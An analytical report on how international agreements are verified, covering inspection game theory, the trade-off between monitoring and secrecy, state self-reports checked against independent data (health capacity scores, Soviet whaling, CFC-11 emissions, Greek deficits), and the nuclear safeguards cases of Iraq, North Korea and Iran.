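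These calculations depend on how many parties are cheating, which is usually unknown. To estimate the number, inspectors would have to investigate a random sample of the parties they had cleared as well as the alarms, because some cheats pass the check.

### Why both sides randomise

Inspections cost money, so an inspector who was sure that a party would comply would not check. But a party that was sure nobody would check would cheat. No fixed plan is stable, so in the usual solution to an inspection game both sides randomise.

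Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. Suppose, with invented prices, that a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. The inspector checks 5 per cent of passengers, so the expected fine is €3, the same as the fare. Passengers dodge the fare 2.5 per cent of the time, so the expected revenue from a check is €1.50, the same as its cost. Neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour. Five per cent is also the deterrence threshold, since a dodger gains €3 if nobody checks and loses a net €57 if somebody does.

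The result implies, oddly, that each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs. Doubling the fare would therefore double the rate of checks but leave the rate of fare-dodging unchanged.

Munich's figures fitted only part of the model. The fare, the fine and the frequency of checks were related roughly as predicted, but fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas the model predicts they would cover all of it. Avenhaus suggests that passengers' travel habits vary too much for a model of one average passenger, and that regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, which would mean the inspections were less random than they looked.

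In his treaty version, false alarms harm the inspecting agency, and it inspects only if the benefit of real alarms at least equals that harm. If a false alarm harms the agency as much as a successful detection benefits it, a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent lead the state to cheat about one time in 19. Exactly half the alarms are then real. The example with 100 parties is therefore close to the point at which such an agency would no longer find inspections worthwhile.

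A treaty that accepts cheating one time in 19 isn't very satisfactory, and Avenhaus shows that the agency can do better if it always inspects and credibly announces in advance how readily it will raise an alarm. If it sets the right threshold for an alarm, the state's best response is to comply. Fixed inspection quotas in a treaty may help make the commitment to inspect credible, because they stop the agency from skipping inspections to save money whenever it expects the state to comply. The dates of the visits can still be random.

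Randomising dates is less effective when the state can see the inspectors come and go. Von Stengel (2014) generalises a classic game, due to Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods. Suppose an agency has one visit a year and picks the quarter at random. A state that must choose in advance when to cheat faces a 25 per cent chance of a visit in that quarter. But if the inspectors come and go in February, a state that can wait knows it is safe for the rest of the year. To prevent this, the agency could keep a visit in reserve or retain the right to return.

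Arms control officials have often objected that these games treat a state as a possible cheat even after it has ratified the treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without calculating what the state would gain by cheating. More troublingly, the games assume that the inspector wants to find violations, which may be untrue of an auditor paid by the company it audits. If the games are right, inspection records should show that violations become more common when inspections become more expensive, and that they cluster just after visits if parties have learned the schedule.

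### Inspections that reveal too much

Rival states rarely agree to disarm, which is puzzling if near-perfect inspection is possible and disarming would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections intrusive enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state.

In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. The watching state can rely on its own satellites and spies, or the other state can admit inspectors, which raises the probability τ of detecting secret arming in each period. An agreement deters arming if

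$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda W-k$$

λ is the chance that the secret effort produces a weapon in one period, and k is the cost of the effort. W is the value of having the new weapon instead of suffering punishment, S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The state forfeits S if the monitor catches it, and also if it succeeds, because everyone then learns of the new weapon. A weapon that is faster to build or more decisive therefore needs closer monitoring, as in the simpler model.

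If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter a state from arming, but not so much that the other state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and both states keep arming even though they would prefer an agreement.

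Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so each country could watch the others without inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories, however, could quickly switch to bombers, and a limit on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain resisted these partly because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that its security depended on nobody finding out. (Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine this problem more generally, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses.)

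Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. The office responsible for hiding its weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq mainly obstructed visits to this office and to presidential palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. This false alarm had enormous consequences, but the model leaves out false alarms, so it captures only part of what went wrong.

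One way to ease the trade-off is to design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. For the 1987 treaty it proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged this level of transparency sufficient.

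States can also use a third party, which inspects freely but tells the other side only whether the inspected state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets, but both sides have to trust the third party to be competent, impartial and discreet. Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors. Managed access, which lets the inspected state restrict what inspectors see, also limits exposure, but a cheating state can use the same rules to hide evidence.

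The historical cases support the theory fairly well, but they are not a strict test. Coe and Vaynman knew how each negotiation had ended, and they judged how severe the trade-off was mainly from what officials thought and said. A state that intends to cheat also has a reason to complain about spying. It would be more convincing if researchers rated the severity from technical facts, without knowing the outcome, and then checked whether the ratings predicted which negotiations succeeded. They would also have to consider other explanations, such as domestic political change. Vaynman argues in a later book that a new leader or social unrest, for example, can make arms control possible. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings may prefer a lightly monitored one.

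### Are most breaches deliberate?

All of these models treat a breach as a choice, but Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording or from a lack of money, staff or expertise. Scholars call this the management view, because it recommends reporting, clarification and practical help instead of punishment.

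The best case for this view is that governments negotiate treaties for years and don't have to sign them, so they rarely promise something they already plan to break. If a government then fails because it has no one to inspect its ships, raising p or L won't make it comply. Punishment could even do harm, because a government that suffers for admitting a failure will be less candid next time. When secretariat officials told GAO why environmental reports were missing, they mostly gave practical reasons like this. Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty doesn't need perfect compliance, only an acceptable level given the interests it protects.

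The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may reflect shallow promises. They measure an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. If a country already plans to cut its emissions by 10 per cent, it has nothing to gain from breaking a promise to do so. In the deterrence model G is then zero, and hardly any checking is necessary. A promise to cut emissions by 40 per cent might be very tempting to break, and reporting and advice would not remove the temptation.

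This objection is strong because it explains the same evidence. Both sides accept that states mostly comply. In a 1998 survey of the field, Simmons notes that even some leading realists, who doubt that law restrains powerful states, would agree. But states choose which promises to make. If they avoid deep commitments that nobody will enforce, the record will mostly show them keeping shallow ones, and it can't show that help and reporting would be enough for deeper ones. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also found that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, although Dai notes that these treaties had no formal enforcement provisions.

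The enforcement view is more persuasive for agreements that require burdensome changes, while the management view fits routine duties and poor countries better. It is not always clear which view applies, because a government can choose to remain unable to comply. A government that profits from lax ship inspections, for example, has little reason to hire inspectors, and can then truthfully report that it lacks the staff to comply.

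The management view predicts that money and technical help will improve compliance even if penalties stay the same. A donor could test this fairly by giving such help to eligible countries in random order. The enforcement view predicts that breaches will increase as a treaty's demands become stricter, unless penalties increase too. Testing this requires an estimate of what each country would have done without the treaty, which is hard to make and open to dispute. Both tests also need compliance data that don't depend on the country's own account, because a government that cheats can blame confusion or a staff shortage.

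## Self-reports compared with independent measurements

Researchers can rarely check a government's report against an independent measurement of the same thing. Public health is the best exception. The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to build the capacity to detect and contain disease outbreaks. Every year, governments score their own capacities, such as laboratory testing and surveillance, and send the scores to the World Health Organization (WHO). Since 2016, they have also been able to invite outside experts to score many of the same capacities.

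### Health scores

*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,445 pairs of scores from 93 countries between 2016 and 2023. Each pair is a government's score for itself and the experts' score for the same capacity in the same year. On a 100-point scale, where each of the forms' five levels is worth 20 points, the governments' scores were on average 13.2 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval: 10.3 to 16.0), or about two-thirds of a level.

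The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in 2022–2023. In the latest editions of the two forms, the difference was no longer statistically significant for 25 of the 28 matched capacities. The exceptions were infection control, surveillance of infections caught in health care, and the work of the national office that deals with WHO.

This is encouraging, but a difference that isn't statistically significant can be real. Governments still gave themselves 6 points more on average, and the last period has only 22 evaluations, compared with 52 in the first. If the scores varied as much as before, the margin of error would be about one and a half times as wide, so a gap that was statistically significant in 2017 might not be in 2023.

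Changes to the forms probably explain part of the improvement. The questionnaire that governments filled in before 2018 did not use the five levels. Later forms do, and they list what a country needs to reach each one, which leaves governments less room to interpret the levels generously. Governments may also have become more candid once experts began to visit. In *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, Tsai and Turbat (2020) found that self-scores fell for every capacity between 2016 and 2017, soon after the first external evaluations. They suggest that the prospect of a visit may have discouraged exaggeration, although a shortage of money for preparedness could also have lowered the scores.

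External evaluation is voluntary, so a government that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to request one. Of the 108 evaluations that Bishowkarma and colleagues used, 56 took place in Africa and only two in the Americas. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) reports that rich countries have been slow to take part. An evaluation also begins with the country's own assessment, which visiting experts then check during a week of discussions. If that assessment influences them, the measured gap will be smaller than a fully independent team would find. But a country that hopes for aid has a reason to let the experts find weaknesses, which could widen the gap.

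Self-scores are much better at ranking countries than at showing whether a country has reached a given level. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.92 between self-scores and external scores in 96 countries, even though the external scores were lower. A correlation measures only whether the same countries score high and low on both, so it would have been perfect if every government had scored itself exactly 13 points above its external score.

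The experts' scores are also judgements. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for WHO, point out that nobody has a definitive measure of these capacities, and that earlier studies found no clear link between either set of scores and how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. The 13-point difference therefore shows how far the two assessors disagree, and would be the governments' error only if the experts were right.

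### Whales that nobody reported

Whale catches are easier to measure than surveillance capacity. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits, and its members must report the number, species, sex and length of the whales they kill. The whaling convention had a perfect reporting record in GAO's survey, but some reports in earlier decades were false, and no independent inspectors sailed with the fleets until 1972.

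The Soviet Union ran a secret campaign of illegal whaling for about 30 years from 1948. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham compared the catches it reported with those in the industry's records, which were secret until after the Cold War, and interviewed former whalers and scientists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, about a third. Other counts of the unreported whales differ by less than 2,000. The unreported share was higher in the Antarctic, at 45 per cent, and the pattern of misreporting varied greatly between species.

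| Soviet catches in the Antarctic, 1946–1986 | Reported | Actual | Actual catch as a multiple of the reported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 0.85 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 1.6 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 1.8 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 2.9 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 3.6 |
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 18 |
| Bryde's | 19 | 1,468 | 77 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 | 842 |

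The fleets reported more fin whales than they caught. The reason is still unclear, but they may have had to account for the oil and meat from whales they had not reported. The invented fin whales partly offset the hidden catches of other species, so the difference between the reported and actual totals understates the falsification.

False reports also led the Commission to make a bad decision. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed many undersized female sperm whales but reported mostly males. Other members concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so the Commission lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift some hunting to females, which are smaller. But it was the females that whalers had already severely depleted.

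The real catches became known because people had kept records of them. The Soviet fleets recorded their real catches for internal use, and the biologist D. Tormosov preserved individual records of 51,476 whales from a single fleet. The introduction to Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, describes the public admission, made in a speech to 1,500 scientists at a marine mammal conference.

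Tormosov's records later helped to expose false Japanese reports. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared the true lengths of female sperm whales caught by the Soviet Union in the Southern Hemisphere between 1960 and 1971 with the lengths Japan reported for its own catch there in the same period. Only 153 of the 5,536 Soviet females (2.8 per cent) reached the legal minimum of 11.6 metres. Japan reported that 5,686 of its 5,799 females (98.1 per cent) did, and it put 88.5 per cent of them between 11.6 and 12.0 metres. No natural population has the lengths Japan reported, and the two countries hunted in much the same waters.

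International observers joined the factory ships in 1972, and the share of females in Japan's reported catch that were at least 11.6 metres long fell to 9.1 per cent. Clapham and Ivashchenko had predicted a fall, because observers made cheating much harder. But the Commission lowered the minimum length in the same year, which removed most of the reason to overstate a whale's length. The fall is strong evidence that the earlier lengths were false, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement was due to the observers.

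Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011) note in *Soviet illegal whaling* that illegal Soviet catches continued after 1972 despite the observers on board. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015) write in *What's the catch?* that some observers failed to report violations because they were distracted or colluded with the crew, and that a lone inspector could not be on deck 24 hours a day.

### CFC-11 in the air

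Scientists can check the main claim that countries make under the Montreal Protocol by measuring the atmosphere, because the gases it controls end up there. Countries reported that by 2010 they had ended production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for uses that release them into the air. One of these gases, CFC-11, was used mainly in insulating foam and refrigeration.

Scientists estimate global emissions of such a gas from its concentration in the air. If B is the total amount in the atmosphere and τ is its average lifetime, then emissions are

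$$E = \frac{dB}{dt} + \frac{B}{\tau}$$

The first term is the yearly change in the amount of gas in the atmosphere, and the second is the amount that natural processes destroy each year. As an invented example, suppose the atmosphere holds 5,000 units of the gas and the lifetime is 50 years. About 100 units disappear each year, so if the total falls by only 40, somebody must have released 60.

This estimate depends heavily on the lifetime. If it were 60 years, only 83 units would disappear and emissions would be 43. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* therefore estimates the lifetimes and the emissions together. A change in emissions is easier to establish than their level. If the annual fall slows from 40 units to 27, emissions have risen by about 13 whichever lifetime is right.

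Emissions of CFC-11 should have declined steadily after 2010, but scientists found unexpected emissions between 2012 and 2017, probably from new production that broke the treaty. According to the summary in *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, eastern China accounted for around 60 per cent of the global increase. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were also higher than expected in the region. Both can escape when a factory makes CFC-11, so the region may have produced CFC-11 as well as used it.

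Old foam and refrigerators complicate the comparison because they still contain legally produced CFC-11, which leaks at uncertain rates. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* considers how much of the emissions could come from these stores. They could explain continuing emissions fairly easily, but a sudden increase is harder to explain because equipment worldwide would have to start leaking faster at about the same time.

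Exemptions cause a different problem. The Protocol still allows companies to make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, provided the CFCs are entirely used up. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* argues that some of this production, and some CFCs that form as by-products, go unreported. Carbon tetrachloride has a similar exemption. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses about 12,000 air samples from two sites to estimate the region's emissions at 7.6 ± 1.7 gigagrams a year, more than a decade after the ban on uses that release the gas. This is good evidence of a source worth finding, but it doesn't prove a breach, because some of the gas may have escaped from permitted uses.

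Air samples also can't show whether a government hid the production of CFC-11 or illegal factories hid it from the government.

### Greenhouse gas inventories

Countries mostly calculate their greenhouse gas emissions instead of measuring them. They multiply a measure of activity, such as the number of gas wells, by an emission factor, which is the average amount each well is expected to release. A country with 1,000 wells and a standard factor of 2 tonnes of methane per well per year would report 2,000 tonnes. If ten of those wells have faulty valves and leak 500 tonnes each, the true total is almost 7,000 tonnes, about three and a half times the reported figure, even though the country followed the rules honestly.

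*Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) combined measurements at individual sites with measurements from aircraft, and estimated emissions about 60 per cent above the U.S. government's inventory. The paper suggested that the official methods missed releases during abnormal operation.

Satellites allow such checks on countries that don't admit outside inspectors. Scientists usually start from a map of expected methane emissions, use a weather model to calculate how much methane the satellite should see, and adjust the map until the calculation matches the satellite's measurements. Where clouds block the view, the result stays close to the starting map, which often comes from the same kind of inventory the scientists want to check. They also have to separate human emissions from wetland emissions.

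Such estimates can be favourable to a government. *Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals* (2026) is a recent example from China, whose eastern provinces were central to the CFC-11 case.

### Greece's deficit

Members of the European Union have to report their budget deficits, which should not exceed 3 per cent of GDP. In April 2009 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted Greece's reported deficit of 5.0 per cent of GDP for 2008. That October a new Greek government revised the figure to 7.7 per cent and raised the forecast for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent. By November 2010, after much closer scrutiny, the figures were 9.4 per cent for 2008 and 15.4 per cent for 2009.

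The revision to the 2008 deficit is stronger evidence of misreporting than the larger revision for 2009. Greece reported the 2008 figure after the year had ended, and it was still revised to nearly double. The 3.7 per cent for 2009 was a forecast, which the economic crisis would have made wrong anyway.

Eurostat's check had failed because it depended largely on what the Greek authorities chose to send. In July 2010 EU governments gave Eurostat stronger powers (Council Regulation 679/2010). If it finds significant problems with a country's data, it can examine the underlying accounts of central, regional and local government and of social security funds. A 2011 regulation allowed fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for euro-area countries that misrepresent their figures intentionally or through serious negligence.

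### Lies, weak capacity and different definitions

The Soviet case is the clearest example of deliberate falsification, because the industry had the true figures and the government sent different ones. Investigators rarely find true records like these, so they usually have to look for patterns in the reported figures, such as a cluster just on the legal side of a limit, as in the Japanese whale lengths.

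Errors that favour the reporting country are also suspicious, but less so than they seem, because honest mistakes can also favour the country. In the methane example, a standard factor that leaves out faulty valves will always make the total too low. A country that lacks the staff to find its illegal factories will likewise report too little production.

Differing definitions probably cause much of the gap in health scores. After allowing for development, Tsai and Turbat found no statistically significant link between civil liberties and the size of the gap, though they had expected smaller gaps in countries with strong civil liberties, where journalists and citizens can challenge a flattering report. The odds of a large gap roughly tripled with each step up in development. They conclude that more developed countries mostly interpreted the criteria differently from the visiting experts, but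 they also think that governments with poor civil liberties tended to overrate themselves.

That conclusion is plausible but shaky. The experts' lowest score is one, so a country that gives itself two points out of five cannot have a gap of more than one point. Poor countries therefore had less room for a large gap. Bishowkarma and colleagues, using more evaluations, found an average gap of about 11 points out of 100 in both the richest and the poorest countries, and 17 points in lower-middle-income countries.

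In its January 2010 report on Greece's figures, the European Commission described both poor statistical methods and institutions that left the statistics open to political pressure.

The remedies also differ. Clearer forms may have closed much of the gap in health scores, but they would not have protected humpbacks from the Soviet whalers, who already understood the rules.

### Whether reporting changes conduct

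*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) uses the Convention against Torture to test whether reporting makes governments behave better. The convention requires governments to report to a committee of independent experts every four years. The committee questions their representatives in public and then publishes recommendations.

Creamer and Simmons followed 154 countries from 1988 to 2014. They measured conduct with an existing index of protection from abuses such as torture, killings by the state and disappearances, whose unit is one standard deviation. A country that went through one more review scored on average 0.235 higher two years later. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging the military and police leadership. A single review, considered apart from a country's history of reviews, had a smaller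 effect of 0.150 that was barely distinguishable from zero.

Governments that are already improving may be more willing to report. To account for this, Creamer and Simmons first estimated each country's chance of a review in each year from its wealth, population, political system, treaty record and past treatment of its citizens. They then gave more weight to countries whose behaviour was unexpected given those estimates. In the simplest version of this method, a reviewed country counts five times if its chance of a review was 20 per cent, and 1.25 times if its chance was 80 per cent. The aim is to make reviewed and unreviewed countries alike in everything the researchers could measure.

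Creamer and Simmons could not measure a government's will to improve, so they calculated how large a hidden difference would undermine their result. If reviewed countries would have scored 0.1 higher anyway, the effect is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level. That difference is not large, since one year of reform in Argentina raised its score by more than twice as much. However, countries that never reported started with better scores than the rest and were later overtaken, which would be unexpected if only well-behaved governments took part.

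A government's willingness to report is also a poor guide to how candid its reports are. Creamer and Simmons found that autocracies report about as readily as other governments but often whitewash their records. New democracies report less often, but their reports are unusually good, perhaps because active citizens will read them closely.

The study measures the effect of reporting together with outside scrutiny, so it is not evidence that unchecked reports work. The committee typically receives more than five "shadow reports" from campaign groups and other bodies for each government report, and its members use them to question officials. In their companion article, Creamer and Simmons describe four ways in which the process might help. It may change what officials regard as acceptable, teach them how to comply, give campaigners something to organise around, and develop the law. At least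 the third depends on people outside the government.

The unpublished paper *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (Ma, 2025) comes closer to separating self-reports from outside information. One committee of the International Labour Organization (ILO) relies mainly on governments' reports on conventions they have ratified. Another takes complaints from unions, employers and campaign groups, even against countries that have not ratified any conventions. Ma compared the two committees' effects on workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively in 177 countries between 1985 and 2012, scoring law and practice separately.

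To study the self-reports, Ma took 23 countries that had to start reporting on these rights because they had ratified both of the main conventions on them. Ma matched each with similar countries that had not ratified both. The ratifying countries' laws improved for the first few years, but their practice did not change measurably. The improvement in law was about as large as the difference between a labour code that keeps industrial workers out of unions and one that lets them in.

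The complaints seem to have affected both laws and practice. Each additional report on a complaint was followed a year later by a rise of 0.07 points in the score for laws and 0.11 in the score for practice. These rises are small, since a general ban on unions lowers a country's score by 10 points. A typical country faced about six complaints, each lasting two or three years. With one report per complaint each year, the total rise would be about one point for laws and 1.7 for practice.

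Cambodia ratified both conventions in 1999, when it wanted to sell more clothing to the United States under a deal that rewarded respect for labour rights. Its laws soon became the most protective in the region, but violations of union rights continued. China had ratified neither convention when an international union federation complained about the killing and arrest of workers in 1989. The government protested, but by 1992 it had given the ILO the names of more than 100 labour activists and the charges against them. Campaigners had been unable to get this information, and Ma says it helped free many of the activists.

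Ma explains convincingly that a committee with only a government's own account can check whether a law has changed, but needs unions to tell it whether the police obey the law. The first committee asked governments for more information 1,651 times, but their conduct hardly improved any further when it did, so asking the same source more questions apparently helped little.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the explanation. Ratifying a convention legally obliges a country to follow it as well as to report on it, so the new laws may have little to do with the reports. Complaints also tend to follow bad years, after which some improvement would be likely even without a complaint. The scores for practice come partly from ILO documents. When Ma removed violations that only the ILO had recorded, the effect on practice shrank and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The two committees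 also had to be analysed with different statistical methods, so their results are not directly comparable.

### Why scandals overstate the average error

People study the whaling reports and the Greek deficit figures because they were badly wrong. Few researchers would spend years in an archive to show that a country had reported its whale catch accurately, and few journals would want to publish the result. Famous cases are therefore very unrepresentative of self-reports in general.

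Judging self-reports only by the scandals can greatly overstate their average error. Suppose 95 of the 100 parties to an agreement understate their emissions by 2 per cent and the other five by 50 per cent. The average error is 4.4 per cent, but someone who hears only about the five that caused a scandal would estimate it at 50 per cent, more than ten times the true figure.

But a few inaccurate parties may matter more than the average one. If those five parties produce half of all emissions, the agreement's total is 26 per cent too low, even though 95 per cent of its members reported almost perfectly. One country's dishonest reports were enough to ruin the Commission's statistics on humpback whales.

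Published cases also exclude any falsification that nobody has found. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, where anyone with the right instruments can detect it. Unreported Soviet whale catches left no such trace, and the true number might still be unknown if Soviet officials had destroyed their records. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how wrong the typical report is and undercount the frauds.

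The health scores are a better guide to typical error, because Bishowkarma and colleagues used every country that had both kinds of score in the same year, whether or not anyone suspected it of exaggerating. A gap of 6 to 13 points out of 100 suggests that most of these governments exaggerate moderately but don't make up their results. But they had all agreed to let experts in, and an honest low score harms a health ministry much less than an honest catch report would have harmed a Soviet whaling fleet. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how much governments exaggerate when they have a great deal to gain from lying.

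## Case histories of international inspection

Arms control is a harder test of self-reporting than public health, and the main agreements give outsiders very different powers to check.

| Regime | What the parties declare | Who inspects | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | The IAEA | Agreed points in declared plants, and more places if the state accepts an extra protocol |
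| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, weapons factories and some civilian chemical plants | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Declared sites, and any other site if a party demands a challenge inspection |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Some laboratories, research programmes and disease outbreaks | Nobody | Nowhere |
| New START (2011–2026) | Long-range missiles, bombers, launchers and deployed warheads | The other party | Declared bases, up to 18 times a year |

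Histories of these regimes are good evidence of how inspections work and why they fail, because investigators can often establish afterwards what inspectors looked at and what they missed. But we can't use these histories to work out how often inspectors catch cheats, because we don't know how many cheats were never discovered. If historians know of five cheats and inspectors caught two of them, the detection rate is 40 per cent only if nobody else cheated. If another five went undiscovered, it is 20 per cent. The histories also leave out most of what deterrence achieves, because historians rarely hear about governments that considered cheating but decided against it for fear of inspectors.

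### Nuclear safeguards

A state without nuclear weapons that belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Much of the checking is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, inspectors compare the stock that the books imply with the stock they measure. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = (B + A - R) - E$$

B is the opening stock, A is what arrived, R is what left, and E is the measured closing stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60. It should have 90 left, so if inspectors measure 88, two kilograms are unaccounted for.

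No measurement is exact, so small differences between recorded and measured amounts are normal, but in a large plant they can add up to enough plutonium for several bombs. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera recorded nobody moving the container, inspectors do not have to measure its contents again at every visit. They check a random sample of the other items, using the formula in the IAEA's manual, and send some material to a laboratory.

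Iraq was under this system in the 1980s. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors had no right to enter, and at sites it had never declared.

The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and other governments gave them intelligence about where to look. In June 1991 a team followed one of these leads to a military site near Falluja, where it photographed lorries driving away with huge magnets for enriching uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq had denied having such a programme but admitted to it about ten days later.

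Even the nuclear material Iraq had declared was less safe from diversion than it had seemed. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and build one bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all there, because Iraq had not yet removed any. Bombing stopped the plan in January 1991. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected. Inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq might have had time to use the fuel before inspectors noticed it was missing.

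Inspectors later did better in Iraq. They returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 the IAEA had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The finding was correct, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

North Korea is the clearest case of inspectors on their own catching a false declaration. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

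The samples contained a natural clock. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, the ratio of the two is approximately

$$\frac{\text{Am-241}}{\text{Pu-241}} \approx 2^{t/14.3} - 1$$

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after plutonium is separated and 16 per cent after three, so a laboratory can use it to estimate the date of the last separation. The samples from North Korea pointed to several separations over a few years. The plutonium also did not match the waste, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium somewhere else.

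The samples could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to visit two apparent waste stores that American satellites had photographed. It used its right to a "special inspection", which can cover places a state has not declared. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the treaty. The Security Council called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium plant in 1994, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the violation 14 years before the test, but the response failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

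South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA then had to work out whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors compared the stock with years of operating records from the enrichment plant. After the government disclosed the bomb programme in 1993, they could also visit the former weapons sites and interview staff. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors can therefore check whether a declaration is complete fairly well when the government wants them to succeed.

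In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, largely in response to Iraq. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take samples of dust or soil. The IAEA compares all this with satellite pictures, trade data and scientific papers, so a state hiding an enrichment plant also has to hide the plant's suppliers, researchers and dust.

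The Additional Protocol makes secret programmes harder to hide, but it is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force. North Korea never did, and Iran applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

### Iran without inspectors

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA followed up with inspections and found that Iran had broken its obligations. Years of sanctions and negotiations led to an agreement in 2015 that limited Iran's nuclear programme and allowed extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran gradually stopped keeping to the limits.

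Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That autumn, inspectors returned to several sites that had not been hit, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026. As of mid-November, the inspectors' only recent visit had been to the Bushehr power plant in September, and they had still not entered the bombed sites.

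The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. With further enrichment, this could be enough for up to ten weapons. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that nobody outside Iran has since been able to check how much there is or where it is, so the figure is not a current inventory. Once inspectors lose track of the material, cameras and seals can't help, and the inspectors would have to find it and measure it again.

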